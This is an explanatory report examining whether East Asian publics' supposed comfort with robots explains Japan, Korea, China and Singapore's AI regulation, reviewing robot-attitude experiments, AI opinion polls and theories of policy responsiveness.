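# Public attitudes toward robots and AI safety regulation in East Asia

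## What does it mean to say that attitudes toward robots shape AI rules?

Governments in East Asia regulate artificial intelligence (AI) differently. Japan relies mostly on voluntary guidelines, while South Korea has passed a binding AI law and China has issued several binding rules. Singapore is in Southeast Asia, but most comparisons include it with these three, and its general approach to AI is voluntary. Writers on the region often explain these policies partly by public attitudes. They usually say that East Asians, especially the Japanese, are comfortable with robots and do not fear intelligent machines as Americans and Europeans do, which leaves their governments free to regulate AI lightly.

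Well-informed people make versions of this claim about Japan. Ichikawa (2025), in *Norms in New Technological Domains*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, starts from the premise that a country's culture and society shape how it governs AI. Ichikawa reports that Japanese researchers see religion and popular culture as the source of a calmer view of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people at most mental work. This calmer view, Ichikawa writes, "is thought to be the reason" for Japan's preference for voluntary guidelines. Hiroki Habuka, a lawyer who used to work on digital policy at Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, emphasizes robots. In the public CSIS interview *Unpacking Japan's AI Policy with Hiroki Habuka* (2025), Habuka spoke of a "robot-friendly culture" and suggested that it may go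 back to animist beliefs, in which spirits live in trees and stones as well as in people.

The popular claim combines Habuka's cause with Ichikawa's effect, and neither of them quite makes it. Ichikawa's cause is calm about AGI, not fondness for robots. Habuka does cite fondness for robots, but to explain why Japan promotes AI eagerly. Habuka explains the voluntary guidelines differently, arguing that AI changes too fast and is too complex for fixed rules to keep up.

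### Robots, software and rules

The claim conflates at least three kinds of attitude: feelings about physical robots, such as factory arms or social robots (built to interact with people as companions, carers or guides); feelings about AI software, such as chatbots and programs that score loan applications; and views on what the government should do. Survey questions sometimes blur these too. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), a study of American attitudes, uses a survey in which some items had the single term "robots/AIs", so the answers to those items do not show which of the two respondents had in mind.

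A person can like robots and still want strict rules for robots and AI. For example, a woman and her elderly father might both like PARO, a robot shaped like a baby seal, in his care home. She might still want strict safety tests for it, because her father holds it every day. She might also think that a company should need a licence before its software helps decide who gets a hospital bed.

Real publics show the same mixture. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), a study of attitudes to European Union rules, found that many respondents were both hopeful and fearful about AI. In Japan, the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan*, published in March 2026, describes a public that is gloomy about AI, with around 70% wanting stricter regulation of its development in a 2023 poll. This seems to conflict with Ichikawa's description of the Japanese as relatively optimistic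 about AI. Both may be true, since a person can be unworried about machines ending humanity and still expect AI to take jobs, but anyone who cites "Japanese attitudes" as a cause of AI rules has to say which attitude they mean.

There is some evidence that fear is linked to a wish for rules. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed seven countries, including China but not Japan, Korea or Singapore, and found that individuals who see AI as a high risk support regulating it more. The link is less clear when comparing countries. Support for regulation was among the highest in China, although other surveys find the Chinese public optimistic about AI. Chinese and Indian respondents were also the least inclined to put safety ahead of innovation when they chose between proposals. "Wanting regulation" therefore covers views about both how much government should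 do and what it should aim at.

### Soft law and binding rules

AI safety regulation includes both binding rules and soft law, if they aim to prevent harm from AI systems, including AI-controlled robots. Binding rules are legal duties that the state can enforce through penalties, orders or licences. Soft law means guidelines, codes and principles that no court or regulator can enforce with penalties. A licence requirement for driverless cars and a voluntary guide to testing medical software both count as AI safety regulation, but a subsidy for robot makers does not.

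By these definitions, Japan and Singapore mainly use soft law for AI in general, while Korea and China mainly use binding rules. The labels describe each country's general approach, not every law. Japan has binding safety rules for driverless vehicles, and the Sasakawa article notes that China, Korea and Singapore have all passed laws that severely punish making and spreading non-consensual deepfakes, which are fake images or recordings of real people. A statute can also be soft law. Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in 2025, but according to the International Bar Association's *Japan's emerging framework for responsible AI*, the act creates no enforceable rights or duties.

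Soft law is not always weak in practice. Habuka notes that a Japanese company that follows official guidance may lower its risk of losing a civil suit. Ichikawa argues that most Japanese businesses comply with such norms by custom, although the guidelines often don't reach small firms, and malicious actors ignore them. In *Is Japan's AI Governance Really Soft?*, the law firm Baker McKenzie accepts the label as broadly fair but asks whether it hides the real consequences of non-compliance. A country with soft law may therefore regulate more strictly than its statutes suggest, which matters when comparing public attitudes with AI rules.

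### How opinion can reach policy

Elections are the obvious route. Politicians who want to keep their seats have a reason to follow the voters, and political scientists call the degree to which government decisions follow changes in public opinion policy responsiveness. Soroka and Wlezien, in *Degrees of Democracy*, compare the public to a thermostat and the government to a furnace. Let P be the policy in force and W the policy the public wants. The public's signal for change is then

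R = W − P

When R is positive, people ask for more. If the government responds, P rises toward W and the demand fades. Soroka and Wlezien found both the government response and the fading demand in opinion and spending data from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, though the strength of these effects varied with the policy area and the country's institutions.

In this model, a poll question about whether AI rules should be stricter measures R, the gap between the rules people want and the rules they have, so it cannot rank countries by W, the strictness people want. Suppose, with invented numbers on a ten-point scale of strictness, that the Japanese public wants AI rules at 5 and has them at 2, while the German public wants 7 and has 7. Asked whether rules should be stricter, the Japanese would say yes and the Germans no, even though the Germans want a higher level of strictness.

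The model is also hard to apply to AI rules. Soroka and Wlezien measured budgets, which go up and down every year, and AI rules are harder to quantify. China has no competitive national elections, though its officials do respond to the public to some extent. *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (Chen, Pan and Xu, 2016) describes an online experiment across 2,103 Chinese counties, in which about a third of county governments responded to citizens' demands. A summary of the same work, the China Data Lab's *Exploring Why Authoritarian Regimes Are Responsive to Ordinary Citizens*, reports that oversight from above and some kinds of pressure from citizens can make county governments more responsive. But a county office answering a request is very different from a national regulator drafting AI rules to suit public taste.

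Responsiveness also tends to be stronger when an issue has high salience, meaning that the public cares about it a lot compared with other issues. AI's salience was low as of late 2025. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) notes that the public broadly favours strong AI rules but ranks AI low against other concerns. Politicians may have little to gain from raising AI's salience. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested competing political messages about AI and automation in several countries. The messages shifted people's policy preferences in the expected directions but also made them less likely to take political action.

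Organised interests have more influence over issues that few voters follow. In *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, the closing chapter of a book on company takeover rules in Europe and Japan, Culpepper (2010) finds that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". In a later article, *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, Culpepper (2021) adds that voters can influence governments only when governments think voters are watching, and that handing a quiet issue to a committee of experts, many of them company appointees or managers, favours business. Japan's government gave its AI policy to an expert committee, which reported in February 2025. This fits Culpepper's account of quiet politics, but it does not prove that business got its way.

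Low salience suggests a more modest and probably more defensible version of the claim about robots. Perhaps comfort with machines never pushed any government toward light rules, and only meant that nobody demanded strict ones. Ichikawa comes close to this when describing how little discussion there is in Japan of strong rules that would apply before any harm occurs. But people who are indifferent would be just as quiet as people who are comfortable with robots. Ichikawa also writes that the Japanese public was less interested in AI ethics and governance than people elsewhere, and a government can't tell from the silence of an inattentive public whether it likes robots.

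Officials may also cite polls, but a survey quoted in a ministry's strategy paper does not necessarily mean that public opinion shaped the policy. *Politicians Don't Pander*, an American study by Jacobs and Shapiro, describes "crafted talk", which the political scientist Holian explains as politicians using polls to find appealing words for a policy they have already chosen. A press review quoted on the publisher's page sums up the book's finding as polls having "increasingly less, not more, influence" on policy.

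In principle, public consultation gives citizens a more direct way to influence AI rules. George Washington University's *New Study Shows Public Feedback On AI Is Highly Overlooked By Policymakers* describes AI consultations in three countries outside East Asia. Australia received 510 submissions, the United States 326 and Colombia 73, mostly from academics, firms and policy insiders. If East Asian consultations work similarly, they mainly reflect the views of people who already follow AI policy and show very little about how the wider public feels about robots.

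### How policy can reach opinion

Governments and companies can also shape public attitudes, as scholars of Japan have argued about robots for years. Šabanović (2014), in *Inventing Japan's 'robotics culture'*, studied the makers of PARO and the humanoid robot HRP-2, among others, and found that robotics researchers invoke Japanese culture partly to win social acceptance for their work. Kovacic, in *The making of national robot history in Japan*, describes how companies and the government built a national robot culture by giving modern robots a historical lineage. The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson argues, in a book reviewed by the Japan Society, that robot technologies depend on state support and so tend to reflect state and corporate priorities.

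These works give much more evidence that robots were promoted than that the promotion succeeded. *Staging the Robot*, based on 14 months of fieldwork in robotics laboratories in Japan and Britain, observes that Japanese enthusiasm for care robots comes from the state, industry, media and academia, and often overlooks the people who would have to use them. If so, some of what outsiders take for the Japanese public's love of robots may be the enthusiasm of these institutions.

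In China, the rules themselves may make people more comfortable with AI. In The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?*, some Chinese parents said they were comfortable letting their children use AI toys because they believed the government would not allow harmful ones. The article also describes censors removing posts about crashes that involved autonomous driving, so the confidence people express in China partly reflects what they get to read. A few interviews cannot show how common the parents' reasoning is, but it reverses the popular claim, because strict rules lead to comfort. A survey taken after such rules took effect would find a relaxed public but could not show the reason.

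### Four tests

Four questions can separate these possibilities in each country.

1. Does policy point the way opinion points? If comfort leads to light rules, the most comfortable publics should have the lightest ones. The comparison has to match like with like, so that feelings about robots go with rules for robots and feelings about AI go with rules for AI. With only four countries a match could easily be luck. A clear mismatch is more informative.

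2. Did opinion come first? A survey from 2025 cannot explain a guideline from 2019 unless there is reason to think that attitudes were the same in both years. Change matters as well. In early 2024 Japan's ruling party proposed legal duties for developers of the most advanced AI, and a year later the government's expert committee recommended against new AI-specific regulation. A cultural ease with robots that is supposed to be centuries old cannot by itself account for a turn that took twelve months.

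3. Do official documents cite it as a reason? Strategies, committee minutes and explanatory notes to bills show what officials were willing to give as grounds. A poll cited after the decision is weak evidence, because of crafted talk. Silence is not conclusive either, since officials may take a calm public for granted. The most useful documents are early ones, in which the choice was still open, and any in which officials acknowledge public worry and choose light rules anyway.

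4. Does another cause explain the choice as well? Industrial policy, legal tradition and the political system are the main candidates. Ichikawa, for one, says that precautionary rules are hard to enact in the Japanese legal system and that rigid laws get in the way of innovation, and the International Bar Association places the 2025 Act in a Japanese tradition of "regulation by guidance". If those causes would have produced voluntary guidelines in a country terrified of robots, attitudes add little to the explanation. Nobody can run that experiment. The nearest substitute is to compare places where the public feels much the same and the rules differ, and Singapore and China come close to being such a pair.

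## Are people in East Asia more comfortable with robots than people elsewhere?

The writer Thomas Ramge summed up the popular view in 2018 by calling robots "enemies in Europe, servants in America, colleagues in China, and friends in Japan". Emily Cross, who studies how people respond to robots, quotes this line in the Goethe-Institut's *Culture shock in the robot age* but says research might not fully support such strict divisions.

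There is little evidence that people in East Asia are more comfortable with robots than people elsewhere. Since 2005, psychologists and roboticists have compared Japan with at least nine other countries. Japanese participants were more comfortable with robots than participants elsewhere in some studies and less comfortable in others, and most of the differences were small. Researchers have studied Korea and China much less, and Singapore hardly at all.

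### How researchers measure unease about robots

Many of the comparisons use the Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale (NARS), which Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues developed in Japan in the early 2000s. Respondents read 14 statements and rate each one from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements fall into three subscales:

- Interaction, or how uneasy a person would feel when dealing with a robot. One item is "I would feel very nervous just standing in front of a robot".
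- Social influence, or what a person expects robots to do to society. One item is "I am concerned that robots would be a bad influence on children".
- Emotions, or how a person would feel about robots with feelings. One item is "I would feel uneasy if robots really had emotions".

A few statements are positive, such as "I feel comforted being with robots that have emotions". Researchers reverse the answers to these by subtracting them from 6, so that a 2 becomes a 4. They then average or add up the answers within each subscale, and a higher score always means a more negative attitude.

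The Negative Attitude toward Robots Scale doesn't define the word "robot", so one respondent may imagine a toy dog and another a factory arm. One item in an English version, *Negative Attitude toward Robots Scale (NARS)* (2025), also refers to "robots or artificial intelligences" making judgements, which mixes attitudes to robots with attitudes to AI.

### The first surveys, 2005 to 2007

*A cross-cultural study on attitudes towards robots* (Bartneck, Nomura and colleagues, 2005) reports results on the Negative Attitudes towards Robots Scale (NARS) from 53 Japanese, 24 Dutch and 19 Chinese participants, most of them university students. The Japanese, whom the researchers had expected to be particularly positive, were significantly more worried than the others about the effect of robots on society. The groups did not differ significantly on the other two subscales. The Chinese participants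 all lived in the Netherlands, so their answers are weak evidence about China. *Cultural differences in attitudes towards robots* (Bartneck, Nomura and colleagues, 2005) covers a wider group that also included Germans, Mexicans and Americans. The Americans were the most positive and the Mexicans the most negative, with the Japanese in between.

The largest of these studies, *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo* (Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues, 2007), had 467 participants from seven countries. About half came from online communities for fans of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, and most of the rest from universities. Bartneck and colleagues concluded that, contrary to popular belief, the Japanese were concerned about the impact of robots on society and especially about the emotional side of dealing with them.

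The averages support only part of this. On the interaction subscale, the Japanese scored 1.75, significantly less negative than the Chinese (2.17) and the Germans (2.10) but not significantly different from the Americans (1.49) or the British (1.67). On social influence, they scored 2.63, the third least negative of the seven groups and significantly less negative than the Germans. They had the most negative average only on emotions (2.84), where they differed significantly only from the Germans (2.49). The claim about society therefore fits the 2005 survey of Japanese, Dutch and Chinese participants better than the 2007 one.

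There are other reasons to be cautious about the 2007 figures. Aibo fans were less negative than other participants, and they made up 63% of the Americans and 60% of the Japanese but only 38% of the Germans. The Mexican sample had only 21 people. The paper also breaks the scores down by Aibo membership, with Japanese interaction averages of 3.23 for fans and 2.07 for everyone else. No mixture of those two averages can produce the overall Japanese average of 1.75, so at least one of the three figures must be wrong.

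### Does Japan have "robot mania"?

Questionnaires only record what people are willing and able to report about themselves. MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho (2008) noted in *Does Japan really have robot mania?* that the Japanese see themselves collectively as a robot-friendly culture, and that people unsure of their own feelings may fall back on whatever explanation is popular. They therefore combined a questionnaire with an implicit association test, which infers attitudes from reaction times. Their 731 participants were faculty at Osaka University and Indiana University.

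In this test, people use two keys to sort pictures and words as fast as they can. In one round, robots share a key with unpleasant words, and humans share the other with pleasant words. Another round swaps the pairings. Someone who is faster in the first round associates robots with unpleasantness more strongly than they do humans. Researchers divide the difference in speed by the variability of the person's reaction times to get a "D score", where 0 means no preference.

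On the questionnaire, both groups preferred people to robots, but the Japanese were slightly fonder of robots. On a seven-point scale centred on zero, Japanese men averaged −1.76 and American men −2.23. MacDorman and colleagues compared men with men because 95% of the Japanese participants were male. This difference disappeared on the implicit test, where men in both countries had a D score of 0.40 in favour of humans. Faculty members in both countries also associated weapons more with robots than with humans, the Americans somewhat more strongly.

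MacDorman and colleagues concluded that these small differences "hardly indicate" a culture of robot mania. They suggested that economic structure and government policy, among other things, explain Japan's adoption of robots better than attitudes do. However, an implicit test doesn't directly measure people's beliefs. As the researchers point out, someone can absorb an association between robots and weapons from films without endorsing it.

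*A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* (Diana, Kawahara and colleagues, 2022) used the same combination of the NARS and an implicit test with Dutch and Japanese participants. Of the 669 people recruited, 320 completed both. The two groups differed on emotions in the first experiment and on interaction in the second, and this time the Japanese were less negative. The evidence for an overall difference was weak in both experiments (p = 0.051 and 0.086), and in the second the average totals were almost the same, 36.3 for the Japanese and 36.1 for the Dutch. On the implicit test, participants again showed a mild preference for humans, with no significant difference between the nationalities.

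Dutch participants who gave more negative answers on the NARS questionnaire also showed a stronger implicit preference for humans, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.31. The Japanese data showed no such relationship. The NARS may therefore measure something different in Japan, possibly the popular self-image that MacDorman and colleagues describe.

### Humanlike robots

The Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale (NARS) measures attitudes toward robots in general, not toward particular kinds. *Cross-Cultural Differences in Comfort with Humanlike Robots* (Castelo and Sarvary, 2022) reports three online experiments on whether a robot's resemblance to a human affects Americans and Japanese differently. The experiments started from the "uncanny valley", the idea that robots that look almost but not quite human make people uneasy.

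The first experiment had 393 participants. Each saw a picture of one of three home robots: Jibo, which hardly looks human; Kuri, which looks slightly human; or Nadine, an android with skin and hair. Participants rated how creeped out, uneasy and unnerved they would feel, and Castelo and Sarvary reversed these ratings to get a comfort score from 0 to 10. The second experiment, with 393 new participants, added a photograph of the woman Nadine was modeled on. Some participants read that she was a robot and others that she was human. In the third, 403 people read about Pepper, a customer service robot described as either able or unable to understand and express emotions.

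| What participants judged | Americans | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: Jibo | 7.24 | 6.15 |
| Experiment 1: Kuri | 7.20 | 6.22 |
| Experiment 1: Nadine | 4.87 | 5.47 |
| Experiment 2: Kuri | 6.77 | 6.97 |
| Experiment 2: Nadine | 3.34 | 5.19 |
| Experiment 2: woman labelled as a robot | 4.61 | 5.68 |
| Experiment 2: woman labelled as human | 8.35 | 7.42 |
| Experiment 3: Pepper without emotions | 6.78 | 5.02 |
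| Experiment 3: Pepper with emotions | 5.86 | 5.64 |

Castelo and Sarvary found that the Japanese were clearly more comfortable than Americans only with robots that look very human. Making robots look more human reduced Americans' comfort sharply and Japanese comfort much less. Giving the robot Pepper emotions made Americans less comfortable and the Japanese more comfortable, but the emotional Pepper scored about the same in both countries. In the first experiment, Americans were significantly more comfortable than the Japanese with the robots Jibo and Kuri, which Castelo and Sarvary say doesn't support the belief that the Japanese are more comfortable with robots overall.

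Other studies complicate even this narrower finding. In *Perceived Comfortableness of Anthropomorphized Robots in U.S. and Japan* (Kamide and Arai, 2017), people read a story about a robot with varying numbers of humanlike features, and Americans reported more comfort than the Japanese. Castelo and Sarvary describe a 2014 comparison by Haring and colleagues in which Australians who met a very humanlike android in person rated it more likeable and humanlike than Japanese participants did, but less safe. A thesis by Kanya (2024), *Cultural Variations in Human Agent Interaction*, found that Japanese participants felt more uneasy than Austrians about a robot called Sota.

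Two surveys comparing Britain and Japan, by overlapping teams of researchers, gave opposite answers. In the earlier one, reported in *Examining the Frankenstein Syndrome*, Syrdal, Dautenhahn and colleagues asked 335 people how they would feel about humanoid robots becoming widespread. The British were less negative overall, but they did not want robots to do tasks that call for empathy, caring or independent decisions. In 2015, Nomura, Syrdal and Dautenhahn, in *Differences on social acceptance of humanoid robots between Japan and the UK*, ran an online survey using the NARS and a questionnaire about humanoid robots, and the British were more negative than the Japanese. Nomura and colleagues warned that earlier surveys with the humanoid questionnaire had mixed online and paper responses within a single country's sample, which made its results unstable.

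### Robots in streets and homes

Research up to 2024 was mostly about imagined robots or pictures of companion robots. More recent research is about robots that cities and care services might deploy.

Zeng, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?*, asked people in Germany and Japan about an autonomous cleaning robot about a metre tall. The study focused on passers-by, who have to share the pavement with such a robot without choosing to use it. The final sample was 345 adults (176 German and 169 Japanese), aged 18 to over 75. When asked whether they would accept such robots in their city, Germans averaged 5.74 and Japanese 5.44 on a scale from 1 to 7. The gap is small but statistically significant (p = 0.045), and both averages are well above the middle of the scale. Japanese respondents reported more fear (2.77 against 2.21) and felt more physically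 threatened (3.27 against 2.52), but they expected to enjoy the encounter slightly more. The two groups did not differ significantly in how useful they thought the robot was.

Zeng and colleagues also used a statistical method to estimate which attitudes lead to acceptance. Trust and other people's approval mattered in both countries, but trust affected acceptance directly only in Japan, as did fear. Usefulness and interest had direct effects only in Germany. If this is right, acceptance of public robots depends more on reassurance in Japan, and safety rules might provide it. But the estimates come from a single survey, and the researchers specified in advance that acceptance came last in the causal order, so the result is a hypothesis for experiments to test.

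Care robots are a big part of Japan's image abroad, and Japan expects to be short of about 570,000 care workers by 2040. Chiba University reported in 2025 on a survey of 4,890 older people, family members, care staff and robot developers, with the main results coming from 1,122 potential users and 83 developers. People under 65 and people who followed news about robots were the most willing to use a home-care robot, for themselves or for a relative. About 80% of potential users would share data such as vital signs and voice recordings with health professionals for research, but only 40 to 50% would share them with robotics companies. Both users and developers who supported the robots said that protecting privacy was important. The survey covered only Japan, so it can't show whether people there are more willing to use robots than people elsewhere, but it does show that people can be willing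 to use a robot without trusting the company that makes it with their data.

*Hopes and fears regarding care robots*, a study of newspaper coverage, contrasts survey results from Japan and Finland in its introduction. In a 2015 survey, older Japanese people were very willing to have a robot help with their care, while two Finnish surveys found negative views of robots in elderly care. The surveys asked different questions, so the contrast is only suggestive.

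### Korea, China and Singapore

Japan does not represent the whole region. *What People Assume about Humanoid and Animal-Type Robots* (Nomura, Suzuki and colleagues, 2008) compared Japan, Korea and the United States and found that the Japanese were the most likely to assume that robots have human characteristics such as autonomy and emotions. Koreans therefore differed from the Japanese on a trait that many writers attribute to East Asia as a whole.

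Lee and Šabanović (2014) compared Korea, Turkey and the United States. According to Nautilus' *What the US Could Learn from Asia's Robot Revolution*, 92% of the Koreans wanted robots to have social roles, while 53% of the Americans saw robots as tools. This is the strongest evidence that Koreans are comfortable with social robots, but it concerns what people think robots are for, and a person can want a robot receptionist and still feel nervous around one. The article also makes the broader claim that multiple studies find that Asians embrace robots and Americans are suspicious of them, but the NARS surveys, in which Americans were the least negative group, contradict this.

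*How Human-like Behavior of Service Robot Affects Social Distance* found that Chinese participants perceived a service robot as warmer and more humanlike than Americans did, though the two groups judged its competence about equally. This seems to conflict with the 2007 survey, where the Chinese were more negative than the Americans about interacting with robots. But that survey had only 44 Chinese participants and did not ask about a particular robot. Chinese robots and Chinese people's exposure to them have also changed greatly since then.

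None of the comparisons by Bartneck, Nomura, MacDorman or Castelo and their colleagues included Singapore. *Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots* (Yam, Tan and colleagues, 2023), a review, cites one experiment there, in which people became more favourable to algorithms making healthcare decisions after the researchers drew their attention to unequal access to care. Because that experiment concerned software, it doesn't show how Singaporeans feel about robots, and any claim that they are comfortable with them relies on research from other countries.

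### Companion chatbots

The clearest difference between East Asians and Westerners concerns chatbots, which have no body. Folk, Wu and Heine (2025) ran two studies of social chatbots with 1,659 participants in total, according to the abstract in New Savanna's *There is cultural variability in attitudes toward chatbots* (2025). In the first, 675 university students in Canada imagined talking to a chatbot or to a person. Students of East Asian background expected to enjoy the chatbot more, relative to the person, than students of European background did, and were less uncomfortable with the idea of someone else bonding with a chatbot.

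PsyPost's *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners* reports that East Asian students born outside Canada expected to enjoy a conversation with a chatbot more than those born there, which suggests that upbringing matters as well as ancestry. In the second study, Chinese and Japanese adults were more positive than American adults. Folk and colleagues point to a stronger tendency among East Asians to see human qualities in AI. Whether that tendency comes from religion or popular culture is a separate question.

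The two studies agree, which is impressive because robot studies rarely do. But participants rated conversations they had only imagined, and Diana and colleagues found no difference on an implicit test between Dutch and Japanese participants in their preference for humans over virtual avatars. The two studies' finding is also about companionship, and does not imply that East Asians are comfortable with AI in hiring or policing.

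### Why do the findings conflict?

The use of student samples explains less of the disagreement between studies than one might expect. The surprising Japanese worries reported in 2005 came from students, but in Diana and colleagues' work both a young sample and a middle-aged one leaned the other way, and in Zeng and colleagues' survey of a broad sample of adults, the Germans were more accepting. Unusual samples are a bigger problem. Aibo fans and professors are not typical of any country's population, and in Castelo and Sarvary's third experiment 80% of the Japanese participants were women, compared with 43% of the Americans, although the analysis adjusted for this.

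Castelo and Sarvary found that changing only the robot changed which country was more comfortable. Differences between robots could explain why Germans responded better to a cleaning machine and Americans to Jibo. These differences cannot explain why Australians liked an android more than the Japanese did, or why the order of British and Japanese answers about humanoid robots reversed between surveys.

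Translation could also affect the scores. Bartneck and colleagues had translators put the NARS into six languages and then back into Japanese as a check, but the answer options may still not match. In the Japanese version in Bartneck's *Negative Attitude Towards Robots Scale (NARS) Translations*, the second of the five options means roughly "not so much", which is milder than "disagree". In Castelo and Sarvary's first experiment, the Japanese participants answered in English, and Americans were about one point more comfortable with Kuri. In the second, the Japanese participants answered in Japanese, and Americans were no longer more comfortable. The two experiments also had different participants, so language may not explain the change.

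Some differences between countries may reflect response style, meaning habits in using rating scales. If Japanese respondents avoided the ends of a scale more than Germans did, they would report both less trust and more fear, because both answers would move toward the middle. In Zeng and colleagues' data, as this would predict, the Japanese average was closer to the midpoint on nearly every attitude where the two countries differed significantly, with enjoyment as the main exception. Some of the extra Japanese fear of cleaning robots may therefore be an artefact. In Castelo and Sarvary's second experiment, the Japanese were also less comfortable than the Americans with an ordinary human, which may reflect the same habit. However, cautious use of a scale can shrink a difference but not reverse it, so it cannot explain why emotions made Pepper more welcome in Japan and less welcome in America.

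Researchers favour prior contact with robots as an explanation. Bartneck and colleagues suggested that the Japanese see more robots and so know their shortcomings better, which makes them more critical. Diana and colleagues, who found the Japanese less negative, suggested that seeing more robots also makes robots seem normal. Since contact is used to explain both results, it doesn't predict either. It is also doubtful that the Japanese have more contact with robots. The Osaka professors did report more experience of robots than their American counterparts, but the Japanese in Zeng and colleagues' survey had used robots less than the Germans, and those in Castelo and Sarvary's second experiment came across robots in the media less often than the Americans. Japan also had fewer industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers (390) than Korea (932) or Singapore (605), according to *Hopes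 and fears regarding care robots*.

Contact with robots does seem to matter for individuals. In the 2007 survey, Aibo fans who had played with the robot dog were less negative about interacting with robots and about robots' social influence than fans who had not, although people who already liked robots may have sought it out. In Zeng and colleagues' model, experience also raises acceptance indirectly in both countries. If contact does make people more comfortable, governments and companies create some of that comfort when they put robots in stations, shops and care homes. Comfort created this way comes too late to explain why a government first chose light rules.

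## What do people in Japan, Korea, Singapore and China think about AI and its regulation?

Researchers have studied attitudes to robots mostly through small experiments, but pollsters have surveyed far more people about AI. The largest polls use the same questions in 25 or more countries and together cover Japan, Korea, Singapore and China. Attitudes differ by country. The Chinese are enthusiastic about AI, Koreans are excited by it but expect it to hurt the job market, Singaporeans are excited and nervous in almost equal numbers, and the Japanese are lukewarm. But most people in all four countries think AI needs regulation.

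### Excitement and nervousness

The most recent poll of all four countries is the AI Monitor, which the market research company Ipsos has run every year since 2022. Ipsos (2026) questioned 23,532 adults in 32 countries in March and April 2026. For most questions, respondents said whether they agreed with a statement, such as "Products and services using artificial intelligence make me nervous".

| Share of respondents who say that | China | Korea | Singapore | Japan |
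|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI products make them excited | 83% | 74% | 61% | 47% |
| AI products make them nervous | 40% | 40% | 58% | 31% |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 85% | 67% | 68% | 50% |
| AI will improve their country's job market | 55% | 14% | 25% | 17% |

The countries rank differently from row to row. Koreans were almost as excited about AI as the Chinese, but they were the least likely of the four to expect it to improve the job market, and 55% expected it to make the job market worse. Singaporeans saw the benefits of AI about as often as Koreans did but were far more nervous. The Japanese were the least excited and the least nervous.

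Ipsos (2025) called Japan an outlier in its 2025 poll, "neither excited nor nervous". That is a fair summary, but the poll supports "not nervous" more strongly than "not excited". Among Japanese respondents, 54% disagreed that AI products made them nervous and only 29% agreed, which gives some support to Ichikawa's picture of a calm public. They were more evenly split on excitement, with 46% agreeing that AI products excited them and 40% disagreeing.

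Familiarity with AI does not seem to explain why people are calm about it. Only 41% of Japanese respondents told Ipsos that they had a good understanding of what AI is, the lowest share in the 30 countries polled that year, where the average was 67%. Yet in Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2025), which gives the full results of a poll in 25 countries, 53% of Japanese respondents said they had heard or read a lot about AI. This was the highest share in any of the countries, compared with 21% in Korea.

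All four publics were more excited than nervous about AI in 2026. Australians (36% excited, 67% nervous) and New Zealanders (40% and 65%) were more nervous than excited, which gives some support to the idea that people in East Asia are more positive about AI than people in the West. But enthusiasm is common elsewhere in Asia too. Indians (79% excited, 63% nervous), Thais (77% and 61%) and Malaysians (71% and 53%) were also more excited than nervous. All three were much more excited than the Japanese, who were less enthusiastic than their neighbours despite Japan's reputation for loving robots.

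In 2025, Ipsos checked whether countries with older populations were more hesitant about AI and found that age was not the main explanation. It thought economic expectations explained more, because the publics most excited about AI were usually those most convinced that it would help their economies. China fits this pattern well, as 77% of Chinese respondents in 2026 expected AI to improve the economy. Korea fits less well, since its public is excited about AI but pessimistic about jobs.

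In every Asia-Pacific country that Ipsos polled in 2026, most people said they used AI tools without always trusting them. The share was highest in China, at 79%.

### Trust in AI and the wish for regulation

Ipsos asks little about regulation. The best source on that is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. It surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries, just over 1,000 in each, between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. Each respondent answered questions about one kind of AI: AI in general, generative AI such as chatbots, AI in healthcare, or AI in personnel management.

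Gillespie and colleagues measured trust by asking people how willing they were to rely on an AI system's output and to share information with it. On a scale from "completely unwilling" to "completely willing", anyone on the willing side of neutral counted as willing to trust AI. The share was 68% in China, 50% in Singapore, 44% in Korea and 28% in Japan, compared with an average of 46% across all 47 countries. Only Finland (25%) was below Japan.

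Support for regulation varied much less. About 68% of Japanese, 67% of Singaporeans, 64% of Koreans and 63% of Chinese agreed that AI needs regulation, compared with an average of 70% across all 47 countries. In a random sample of 1,000 people, chance alone can move a percentage by about three points either way, so most of these differences may not be real. China and Japan differed by 40 points in trust but by only about five points in support for regulation, which suggests that many people who are comfortable with AI still want it regulated.

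People in the four countries do differ in how they judge existing rules. Gillespie and colleagues combined responses to four statements, including that current law helps make AI safe and that there are enough safeguards for the respondent to feel comfortable. Agreement was 69% in China, 52% in Singapore, 37% in Korea and 23% in Japan. Half of Japanese respondents disagreed and the rest were neutral. Japan, Finland and New Zealand tied for the lowest agreement.

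The four publics want regulation to a similar extent, but the Japanese are much less satisfied with existing regulation. Under Soroka and Wlezien's thermostat model, demand for new rules should therefore be strongest in Japan and weakest in China. Japan's government quoted a poll on AI attitudes in its 2025 report on AI policy, so officials there have looked at this kind of evidence.

However, 83% of respondents across the 47 countries were unaware of any law, regulation or government policy on AI in their own country. Awareness was highest in China, at 49%. It was 24% in Singapore and below 17% in Japan and Korea. Many of the people who called Japan's safeguards inadequate were therefore probably expressing general unease, perhaps about AI or the government, rather than judging particular guidelines. Korea's National Assembly passed the country's AI law on 26 December 2024, in the middle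 of the fieldwork.

People can also agree that AI needs regulation without preferring a particular kind. Across the 47 countries, majorities supported every type of regulator that Gillespie and colleagues suggested: international law (76%), industry and government together (71%), the national government (69%), the AI industry itself (65%) and a new independent regulator (64%). People could support both state regulation and industry self-regulation, and no question made them choose between binding rules and soft law, so the results cannot show whether the Japanese would be content with voluntary guidelines that worked.

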